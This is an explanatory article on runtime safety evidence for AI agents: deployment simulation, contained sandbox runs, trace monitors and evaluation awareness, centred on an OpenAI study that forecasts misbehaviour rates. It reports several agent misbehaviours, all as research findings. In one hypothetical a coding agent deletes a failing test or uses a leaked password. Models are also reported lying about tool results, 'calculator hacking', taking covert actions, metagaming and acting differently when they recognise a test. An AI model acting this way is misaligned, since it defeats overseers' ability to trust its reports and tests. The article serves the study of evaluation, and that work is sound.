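# Runtime safety evidence for AI systems: deployment simulation, tool-use tests, traces and agent controls

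## What counts as safety evidence for an AI system?

Runtime safety evidence comes from observing an artificial intelligence (AI) system in use, or under conditions built to match its use. Developers have relied for longer on *static evaluations*, which score a model on prompts or tasks written or selected in advance. Static evaluations are still the main form of safety testing before release, but they were designed for models that answer questions, and many models now also act. An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. An agent can cause harm directly, for example by deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's bad answer mostly causes harm through the person who reads it.

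A software company might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test in its code repository. The test is a small program that checks whether another program rounds invoices to the nearest cent. The agent can run commands in a terminal and has access to the team's messages. It may find the rounding error and correct it. It may also delete the test, which removes the failure but leaves the error in place. Or it may find a customer database password that a colleague posted months ago and use it to look at real invoices. This might help with the repair, but nobody at the company agreed to it. How much an evaluator learns about such behavior depends on what they examine and under what conditions.

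### The model and the system around it

The model is a trained network, here a large language model (LLM), that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file on its own. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components that support practical use. For an agent, the main component is the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits. Some writers call it a scaffold.

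The harness works in a loop. It sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, for instance to run the invoice test. The harness runs the command or blocks it, then adds the result to the text that the model receives next. A request and its result together form a *tool call*. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. A run's *trajectory* is its full sequence of messages, reasoning and tool calls, and a *trace* is the stored, time-ordered record of that trajectory.

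*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers by Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a result about a model does not automatically hold for a product that contains it. For example, the same model could run in one harness whose terminal has no network connection, making the posted password useless, and in another whose terminal can reach the customer database. The same command could be harmless in the first and expose customer data in the second. The network block is a *runtime control*, a limit that the surrounding software enforces while the agent runs. Other runtime controls include permissions limited to certain folders, a sandbox (an enclosure that restricts what the agent can affect outside it) and a requirement that a person approve an action.

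People are part of the system too. An engineer who reads every change will notice a deleted test that someone who approves everything by reflex would miss. The *work context* consists of the files, accounts, tools, instructions and history of a real job. It includes details that a person inventing a test case would leave out, such as the old message with the password in it.

### What it can do and what it tends to do

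A second distinction is between ability, which the literature usually calls "capability", and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capability as what a subject can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter account from philosophy, on which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". An agent that does not open the database may be unable to, or may not have tried, and an observer would see the same behavior in both cases.

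Almost any agent with a terminal and a working password can open a database. To measure its propensity to do so unasked, an evaluator has to give it an ordinary task, such as repairing a test, leave the password where the agent can find it, and observe whether it opens the database. Instructing the agent to open the database would only test whether it can.

The two properties also behave differently as quantities. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, commonly model the chance of success on a task as

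P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the passage from failure to success, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot be right for propensities, since a subject can have too much of one as well as too little. They multiply two such curves:

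P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and A rescales the curve so that its peak is 1. Success is likely only when θ is between the limits. As u goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for ability. For the coding agent, θ might stand for readiness to act without asking. If θ is very low, the agent interrupts an engineer before every command, and if it is very high, the agent opens the customer database without asking.

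To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions easy enough that ability would not decide the result. They then pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other of four tendencies, including risk aversion. A tendency estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on other tasks, and ability and tendency together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. This is decent support for treating ability and tendency as separate quantities, but weaker support for forecasts about agents at work, because the experimenters induced the tendencies deliberately and the models only had to pick an option from a list.

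They write that existing propensity tests confuse tendency with ability when situations vary in difficulty, and this criticism applies more widely. A weak coding agent may have a spotless record because it never found the password. A more capable successor will find it, so the company can learn little from the earlier record about how the successor will behave.

Propensity also depends on circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of agents that work across several organisations, defines propensity as something measured under deployment conditions, and warns that evaluations based on historical data can become outdated as those conditions change. The less a company knows about where its agent will operate, the more its evaluation must rely on ability. Relying on ability alone is cautious, but it means treating every agent with a terminal as though it will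 misuse it.

### Four kinds of evidence about one repair

A static evaluation of the repair job might give the model the broken code and a few of the team's messages as text, then ask what it would do next. A grader marks the answer. The evaluator observes the model's written replies to known inputs and can compare different models on the same inputs. The test carries little risk of harm because the model's answer doesn't affect any file or account. Applying the result to the office assumes that the prompts resemble the situations that matter and that the model would behave the same way there. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, puts the second assumption in doubt.

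In a *deployment simulation*, the developer gives an unreleased model the opening part of real past conversations and studies its replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes an even sample of recent user turns, discards everything that came after each one, and has the new model write the next response. For the repair job, the developer would take a session in which an engineer asked last month's agent to fix the invoice test, cut it off after the request, and give it to next month's agent. Because the sample mirrors actual use, the developer can estimate *prevalence*, meaning how often a given misbehaviour occurs in a stated body of use, for example per 100,000 assistant turns. Hand-picked prompts cannot give this rate, however many there are, because whoever picked them also determined how often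 misbehaviour would come up.

When an agent is simulated, something has to answer its tool calls. Williams and colleagues note that connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the leaks and damage that the evaluation was meant to forecast. For coding agents, they therefore had a second language model supply the tools' output. That model had a copy of the codebase from the time of the original session, where it could run commands that needed nothing from outside. The simulation assumes that this output is realistic and that future requests will resemble recent ones. It doesn't endanger customer databases, but replaying users' conversations puts their privacy at risk. For its ChatGPT experiments, OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models.

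In a contained run, the agent uses working tools in an invented office. The evaluator copies a repository into a sandbox, adds a made-up message archive with a password planted in it, sets up a dummy database, and starts the agent. Because commands really run and files really change, the evaluator can compare what the agent reports with the state it leaves behind. A simulation with made-up tool output can only approximate this check. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a coding agent might report that all tests pass after removing one of them. Since a model's behaviour varies between runs, the evaluator needs to repeat each task. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

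A contained run can be hard to distinguish from a static evaluation. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, gives agents real bug reports from popular open-source projects and passes a repair if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. The tasks are fixed, as in a static evaluation, but agents use tools to solve them, as in a contained run. As safety evidence, a contained run adds a record of what the agent did to its environment while making the repair, which a pass mark leaves out. It assumes that the simulated environment is enough like a real one and that the sandbox contains the agent's actions. If the sandbox has a gap, the agent could harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

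The two methods are realistic in different ways. A deployment simulation uses real requests but mostly simulated tools, while a contained run uses real tools and simulated requests.

Records of real use have both. The company puts the agent to work, stores the traces and runs a *monitor* over them, a program, often itself an AI model, that reads traces and flags misbehaviour. Such records can be extensive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents, in its coding product Claude Code and through the interface that it offers to outside programmers. The passwords in real use are real, so the evidence doesn't depend on fake ones being convincing. It does depend on the traces being complete, on the monitor catching what it should, and on later users and tasks being like the earlier ones. The drawback is that the harm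 comes before the evidence. The company may learn that its agent can empty the customer database only after the agent has done so and customers have been harmed. Developers can limit who is exposed at first through *internal deployment*, the use of their own model for their own work, often before release. Their own staff and systems are then the first at risk, although an agent with access to a company's accounts can also do harm well outside the company.

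### Two figures that support different claims

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of harmful prompts and that its agent exceeded its permissions in 3 of 100,000 runs (both figures are invented for illustration). The two results are not comparable, even though the 0.003% failure rate for permissions looks far more reassuring than the 1% failure rate for refusals.

The refusal figure describes a model's responses to a set of prompts collected because they were harmful. It supports a claim about how well the model resists harmful requests, but it doesn't measure how often such requests arrive. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the model complies with 1% of those, as it did with the collected prompts, it complies with a harmful request about once in a million requests overall. An attacker who can try 100 times, with an independent 1% chance each time, has about a 63%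 chance of succeeding at least once. The figure is irrelevant to the invoice test, because "repair this test" is a harmless prompt that the agent should not refuse.

The permissions figure measures a system over runs of ordinary work, so it supports a claim about frequency. At a million similar runs a month, the company should expect around 30 violations. That estimate is rough because it rests on only three events, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000. If the monitor misses half of the violations, the true rate is twice the reported one. The count also doesn't reflect severity, so looking in the wrong folder is recorded the same way as emptying a database. It depends, too, on how broad the permissions were, since a company that lets its agent do anything will record no violations.

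A low rate in ordinary use also shows little about attackers, who may be absent from the sample, or about very rare disasters. OpenAI's summary of its method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), states that the approach cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI presents it as a complement to adversarial evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would have to specify which kind of figure supports each claim.

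### An older practice: runtime verification

Software engineers were checking programs in operation long before language models existed. *Runtime verification*, which took its name from a 2001 workshop, compares a running program with a written specification. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu did early work on it at NASA's Ames Research Center, with spacecraft and rovers in mind. An engineer states a property in a formal language, and a tool turns it into a monitor. The engineer also sets up the program to report relevant events as it runs, and the monitor checks the sequence of events against the property, either during the run or afterwards from a log. One textbook property requires a program working through a list to confirm that another item exists before taking it. Competent readers of a recorded run will agree on whether it satisfies that rule.

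Runtime verification covers only the runs that actually take place. A mathematical proof would cover all possible runs, but is often infeasible for large programs. Evidence from agents at work involves the same trade-off, and there is usually no specification to check the agent against. An instruction such as "Repair the failing test" is not a specification, since deleting the test would satisfy it literally. The engineer expects things she did not write down, for instance that the test should still check rounding afterwards and that the agent should not use a password posted for someone else. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same initial specification and reach different conclusions about how the AI should handle unusual cases. Careful wording does not always prevent such problems. In a flight-booking evaluation that Anthropic describes, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole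 in the airline's policy that led to a better solution for the customer, but the evaluation as written scored this as a failure.

Exact rules can cover parts of the job, such as "never write outside this folder" and "never connect to the customer database". A conventional monitor could check these rules, and a runtime control could enforce them outright. Deciding whether the repair was honest takes judgement, so developers mostly use a language model as the monitor and give it a plain-language description of misbehaviour. That model can misread a trace in ways that a formal rule cannot.

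## Why can a model that passes its tests behave differently in use?

A test predicts behaviour in use only if it puts a model in the situations that users will, in roughly the same proportions, and only if the model responds as it would to a user. Williams and colleagues argue that pre-release tests generally fall short on all three. Each shortcoming needs its own remedy. Writing ten times as many prompts covers more situations, but someone still chose the prompts, so their mix may not match real use, and the model may still recognise them as a test.

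### Situations that nobody tested

Evaluators write tests for failures they have seen before or can imagine, but a new model may fail in other ways. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. OpenAI was not tracking the behaviour when it released the model, and a mathematics test would not have caught it if the answers were correct.

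Adding prompts helps when the tests lack a situation, but not when they cover it and no grader checks for the failure. Even with the right grader, a small sample will often miss a rare failure. GPT-5.4 hacked the calculator in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns of real traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 turns would have about a 70% chance of containing no cases.

The gap between behavior in tests and behavior in use is wider for agents, because every tool result can change what the agent does next. For example, an evaluator who plants a customer database password in a team message has not tested what a coding agent does when it finds the password in a configuration file.

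### Prompts chosen because they are hard

Suppose the tests did cover every kind of situation. The overall failure rate would still depend on the mix. If a share w_k of real use is of kind k, and the model fails in a fraction f_k of such cases, its failure rate in use is

r = Σ w_k f_k.

A test suite replaces the shares w_k with whatever proportions its author chose. Every f_k can be right and the sum still badly wrong.

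The ranking of two models can come out wrong too. Say that the password is within reach in one repair job out of 1,000. Agent A uses it in 20% of those jobs and otherwise behaves well. Agent B uses it in only 10% of them, but deletes the failing test in 1% of ordinary jobs. A suite that plants a password in every task and watches for its use will report 20% for A and 10% for B. At work, A misbehaves in 0.02% of jobs and B in about 1%, some fifty times as often. (The figures are invented.)

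OpenAI's test results differ from its measurements of live use in both level and trend. Its system cards, the reports published with new models, include results on "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that had earlier drawn misbehaviour. On the self-harm prompts, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies 4.7% of the time. In production, meaning live use by the public, Williams and colleagues measured 5 unsafe replies per 100,000 turns, a rate roughly 900 times lower. OpenAI does not present the 4.7% as a production rate, but changes in the test score often fail to match changes in that rate too. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe replies to the hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns.

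Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which a production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Results on the hard prompts changed in the same direction in seven of them, about as often as expected by chance. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model scored zero on the hard prompts, so the test could not show a change. The study covers one company's traffic and one way of picking prompts, and other test suites may predict changes better.

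### Tests that models recognise

Test prompts contain signs that they are tests. An exam question has one clear answer, and a scenario designed to tempt an agent into misusing a password puts the password where the agent will almost certainly find it. If a model's reply depends on such signs, the test measures how the model behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves in use. In 2024, Anthropic reported an early case of a model noticing such a sign. During a retrieval exercise, Claude 3 Opus speculated that an odd sentence was there "to test if I was paying attention".

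In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* began systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's group gathered 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests. The group scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

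Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer material and twelve models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each commercial family did best within that family. Every judge, whichever company had made it, rated conversations as more like real use when Claude had written the replies, and changing the choice of transcripts could change the models' ranking. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though all twelve scored far above chance.

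Li and colleagues examine models' ability to sort transcripts on request, but not their propensity to wonder about tests unprompted and act on their conclusions. The main early evidence on that propensity came from a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the study, which investigated scheming, where a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information that matters to the task.

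Researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting. In 26 evaluations that other researchers had built independently of the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

Successful training could explain the thirtyfold fall in covert actions, but so could models getting better at spotting tests. The trained models did reason about being tested more often than before. To find out whether this reasoning affected behavior, the researchers edited the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting). Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about evaluation and rarer when they inserted such passages.

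On a separate set of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI says one possible reason for the smaller drop is that the model was aware of being tested, but cautions that the two measurements use different methods.

### GPT-5.2 in tests and in production

Williams and colleagues measured the difference between tests and real use for one model, GPT-5.2. They compared its production conversations with its runs on static evaluations, including alignment tests for scheming and reward hacking, and skill tests such as SWE-bench and a mathematics competition. They also replayed real conversations through GPT-5.2, as in a deployment simulation, and applied three measures to all the data.

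For *evaluation detection*, a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read a whole trajectory and labelled it a test or real traffic. For *stated awareness*, a monitor checked the model's reasoning for an explicit conclusion that someone was testing its alignment. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, defines the third measure, *metagaming*, as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's narrative. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the story. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will catch its shortcut is metagaming, whether or not it believes it is being evaluated.

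| Measure | Static evaluations | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation detection | 98.9–100% (all kinds) | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.87–76.03% (alignment tests) | 0.12% |

In the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. The rate of stated awareness was therefore at most about 0.05%, far below the lowest figure for the alignment tests.

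The top row looks the most dramatic but probably matters least. The detector relied largely on obvious cues of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Recognising a mathematics competition does no harm if the model simply tries to solve the problems. Some of the "errors" in production were also understandable, since they mostly involved users who were informally testing ChatGPT or wanted help with school assignments. The lower rows are more troubling, because an alignment test is supposed to show how a model behaves when it does not recognise that it is being tested.

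However, a pre-release test is harder to disguise than a replay of GPT-5.2's own conversations, because the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and the change of style might reveal the test. Williams and colleagues found little sign of this in GPT-5.4. When it continued conversations from GPT-5.2, 2.7 of every 100,000 turns contained a statement that it was in an evaluation, compared with 2.2 in its own production traffic.

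Metagaming seems to arise from ordinary training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a part of o3's training that came before any safety training and rewarded only skill. During that period, stated awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks concerned alignment. One explanation is that a model tends to score higher when it guesses how its work will be graded.

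### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so even a high detection rate doesn't show that recognising a test changes behaviour. The editing of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning is better evidence, because the researchers changed only the reasoning and behaviour changed with it. In those models and scenarios, written reasoning about evaluation was a cause of the lower rate of covert actions.

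OpenAI claims only that awareness may explain some of the fall from 13% to 0.4%, and the evidence doesn't show that it explains most of it. It is also unclear how the inserted passages worked. A sentence about being tested may change how the model interprets its situation, or it may just act as a reminder to be honest. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, leaves the same question open. Bias fell in almost all the models tested when researchers added a line to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation, but that line may have worked as a warning.

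Editing a model's written reasoning also misses any recognition of a test that the model does not write down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this recognition in the activations (the numbers passed between a network's layers) of six open-weight models. A simple probe distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely correlated with what the model wrote. Test prompts and real chats differ in style as well as purpose, so the probe may partly have detected style. Still, the absence of written awareness is poor evidence that a model has not noticed a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also cites UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 80% of the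 time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Researchers therefore use *steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs, to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to write code in a particular style only during evaluations, and steering made it act during a test as it would in deployment. Results vary for models without such training. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that some models became safer when researchers suppressed test awareness, while others, notably Qwen3, carried out harmful tasks twice as often.

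Anthropic applied steering to Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects elsewhere, according to a system card passage reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be somewhat less safe in use than its tests suggest. Anthropic also suggests that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model detects misuse, and that this would still protect it in real conversations. If so, the steering removed a working safeguard, and the tests were not misleading.

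Other work finds little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had a limited influence on behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (2026) tested an informal belief among researchers that models behave differently when a prompt contains a reasoning tag common in published alignment tests, and found a small effect in the most capable quarter of models.

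Part of the disagreement may come from treating awareness of being tested as one quantity, when what a model thinks a test is for matters at least as much as whether it suspects a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the request as a test of its ability than when it described a test of its boundaries.

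The o3 results fit this. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 encounters information that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as the removal of some of its abilities. Between the end of skill training and release, metagaming on this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which gives o3 an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The second result could mean that o3 had learned to be honest or that it had stopped writing its metagaming down, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya had not yet found a way to tell which.

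A model that recognizes a test can therefore look safer or more dangerous than it is, and no standard correction converts a test score into a rate of behavior in real use. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model too often said it suspected a test. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that this model voiced such suspicions more than its recent predecessors, and that Anthropic turned to internal pilots and to sandboxes it believed the model could not tell from real use. Easier fixes may exist. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, and that it disappeared, even in capable models, once researchers removed instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking.

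### What static evaluations do better

Ordinary traffic contains very few of the cases that worry safety researchers most. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. To test for a failure this rare, researchers can write the dangerous situation into a static evaluation and run it a thousand times, deliberately using a mix of prompts that differs from ordinary traffic. Attackers also distort the mix, because they look for prompts on which a model fails.

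Hard prompts also let testers compare models with fewer samples. Suppose one model gives unsafe replies in 5 of every 100,000 ordinary turns and another in 2.5. A sample of 100,000 turns from each would yield about five cases against two or three, a difference that chance could easily produce. If hard prompts raise the rates to 5% and 2.5%, a thousand of them would yield about 50 cases against 25, which chance is unlikely to explain. Every model gets the same prompts, and outsiders can repeat the test without access to anyone's conversations. But the comparison holds for those prompts, and the violent-crime figures show why it may not carry over to ordinary use.

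Some tests are less affected than others when a model recognises that it is being tested. A test of ability is still fair if the model tries its best, but not if it underperforms on purpose. In tests of propensity, a failure is usually more informative than a pass, because a model that deceives even when it suspects a test is unlikely to be more honest elsewhere. However, Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences.

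## How does replaying past conversations forecast a new model's behaviour?

A deployment simulation forecasts how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, which hard prompts cannot do. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by counting bad replies again, this time in the new model's own conversations. Most pre-release tests lack such a check.

Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described an early version of deployment simulation, called "production evaluations", on OpenAI's alignment research blog in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), these evaluations could predict whether the true rate of a misbehaviour would rise very sharply. The blog post also reported two deceptive behaviours in GPT-5.1: asking users for needless confirmation and using a calculator tool instead of a search. OpenAI announced the fuller method in June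 2026 and published the study alongside it.

### The five steps

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to plan a kitchen renovation, gets a plan, and then asks what the renovation will cost with tax. Williams and colleagues would use this conversation as follows.

1. **Sample conversation openings.** A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. If it picks the question about tax, it keeps that question and everything before it, including the old model's plan, and drops everything after it. The part it keeps is the *prefix*.
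2. **Generate the new model's reply.** The unreleased model answers the question about tax, in software set up to resemble the real product.
3. **Audit for new misbehaviour.** An automated search goes through the new replies looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. **Freeze the graders and estimate prevalence.** The researchers add any important finds to their list of categories. For each category they fix the instructions of a grader, which is itself a language model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
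5. **Repeat the measurement after release.** The same graders, with the same instructions, go through conversations that users have had with the new model.

In the study's notation, r(X→Y) is the rate of a given misbehaviour when the new model X answers prefixes from the old model Y's conversations. It forecasts r(X), the rate once X is in use. For example, r(5.4→5.2) forecasts GPT-5.4's rate from GPT-5.2's conversations.

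The simulation stops after one reply, so it would miss a later exchange in which a real user might dispute the tax figure and the model might invent a source for it. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

The comparison after release tests the simulation but not the graders. If a grader misses half of a model's lies in both samples, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

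### Data, error measure and rival forecasts

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in the "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and extremist propaganda, and the other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

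The sample excludes conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and users who opted out of having their data used to improve models. It also excludes temporary chats, API traffic and Codex. Conversations with attached files were left out because the researchers' software could not process them. The forecasts therefore apply best to consumers' text chats.

To compare a forecast rate r1 with a measured rate r2, Williams and colleagues use the symmetric multiplicative error,

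max(r1/r2, r2/r1).

If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. A ratio suits the data because the rates run from about one per 100,000 turns to more than 300. It fails when a grader finds no cases, since the formula would then divide by zero. The researchers therefore apply Jeffreys smoothing, which turns K cases among N replies into a rate of

(K + ½)/(N + 1).

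Zero cases in 200,000 replies is treated as a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. OpenAI reports a median forecast error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

The simulation has two rivals. One predicts that every misbehaviour will stay exactly as common as it was with the previous model. This "no change" forecast costs nothing. The other uses the Challenging Prompts from OpenAI's system cards, and exists for only nine of the content categories. To turn a score on hard prompts into a production rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category,

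log q = α log x + β,

where x is the share of unsafe replies to the hard prompts and q the rate in production. They fitted it to the results of three earlier models. Three points are very few for a line with two free parameters, so this is a weak rival for predicting rates. GPT-5.4, for instance, gave no unsafe replies to the hard prompts on non-violent crime, and the line duly predicted 0.7 unsafe replies per 100,000 turns in production. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the measured rate was 11.4.

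### Will a misbehaviour become more or less common?

The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes in production rates by a factor of at least 1.5 (92%), while the hard prompts predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those without hard prompts, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

The 54% figure slightly understates how well the hard prompts did, because their three misses on extremism were ties rather than wrong predictions. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. Nine of the 13 cases come from earlier releases that the researchers analysed retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was right in all four cases and the hard prompts in two.

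A larger problem is that the researchers chose the 13 cases by how much the rates had actually changed, which nobody knows before release. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in eight and the hard prompts did so in nine, neither much better than chance. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for a release decision.

Going by the published, rounded rates, the simulation predicted that a rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and it was right about the direction in ten of them. In one of the two misses, it predicted that the rate of help with violent crime would fall by more than half from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the rate in production rose by about a quarter. A forecast of a sharp rise is therefore a good reason to investigate a model before release, though the evidence comes from one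 company and three releases.

### Five forecasts for GPT-5.4

Predicting how common a misbehaviour will be is harder than predicting whether it will become more or less common. The table gives rates per 100,000 turns and each forecast's error.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error of simulation | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
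| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

For extremism, the simulation correctly predicted a rise and came closer than the "no change" forecast, but it understated the new rate by a factor of 3.5. Such small rates are based on very few replies. In GPT-5.2's sample of about 200,000 conversations, a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 amounts to two or three cases.

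For harassment, the "no change" forecast was much more accurate than the simulation. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have given an error of about 13%, whereas the simulation predicted little more than half of the measured rate. The simulation also got the direction of change wrong. The researchers judge direction by comparing the simulated rates for the two models, which showed a slight fall from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4.

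The simulation understated harassment for both models. It gave a rate of 37.6 for GPT-5.2, whose measured rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast to correct for that gap would give about 54, much closer to the measured 63.4. However, correcting the non-violent crime forecast in the same way would make a good forecast worse, lowering it from 12.0 to about 8.

The best result in the table is for lying about tools. This misbehaviour became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

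### No proven advantage over "no change"

Williams and colleagues wanted to show that the simulation beats the "no change" forecast overall, and they did not find support for this. Their test scores a forecast p by how surprising it makes the measured count. If a grader flags K of N replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The researchers took the difference between the two methods' scores in each of the 20 categories and averaged it. They then asked how often an average at least as favourable to the simulation would arise if each category were equally likely to favour either method. The answer was 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The simulation had the better score in 11 categories, but its average was slightly worse.

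A few common misbehaviours largely determine this average. The simulation's success at forecasting lies about tools and its failure at forecasting fabricated facts almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

The simulation beat a forecast of "no change" more often in categories where rates changed more. By multiplicative error, it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because a forecast of no change is more accurate when rates change little. Williams and colleagues also suspect that a fixed bias in their software makes the simulation less accurate, mainly in the stable categories.

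Across 60 forecasts, the study found a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and measured rates. Much of this correlation arises because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. On the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a "no change" forecast, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

Simulation is therefore most useful when a new model differs from the old one, but a developer can't be sure in advance whether it does. Press coverage can easily make simulation look more useful than this. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and the 54% but left out the comparison with "no change".

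### A preregistration with an amendment

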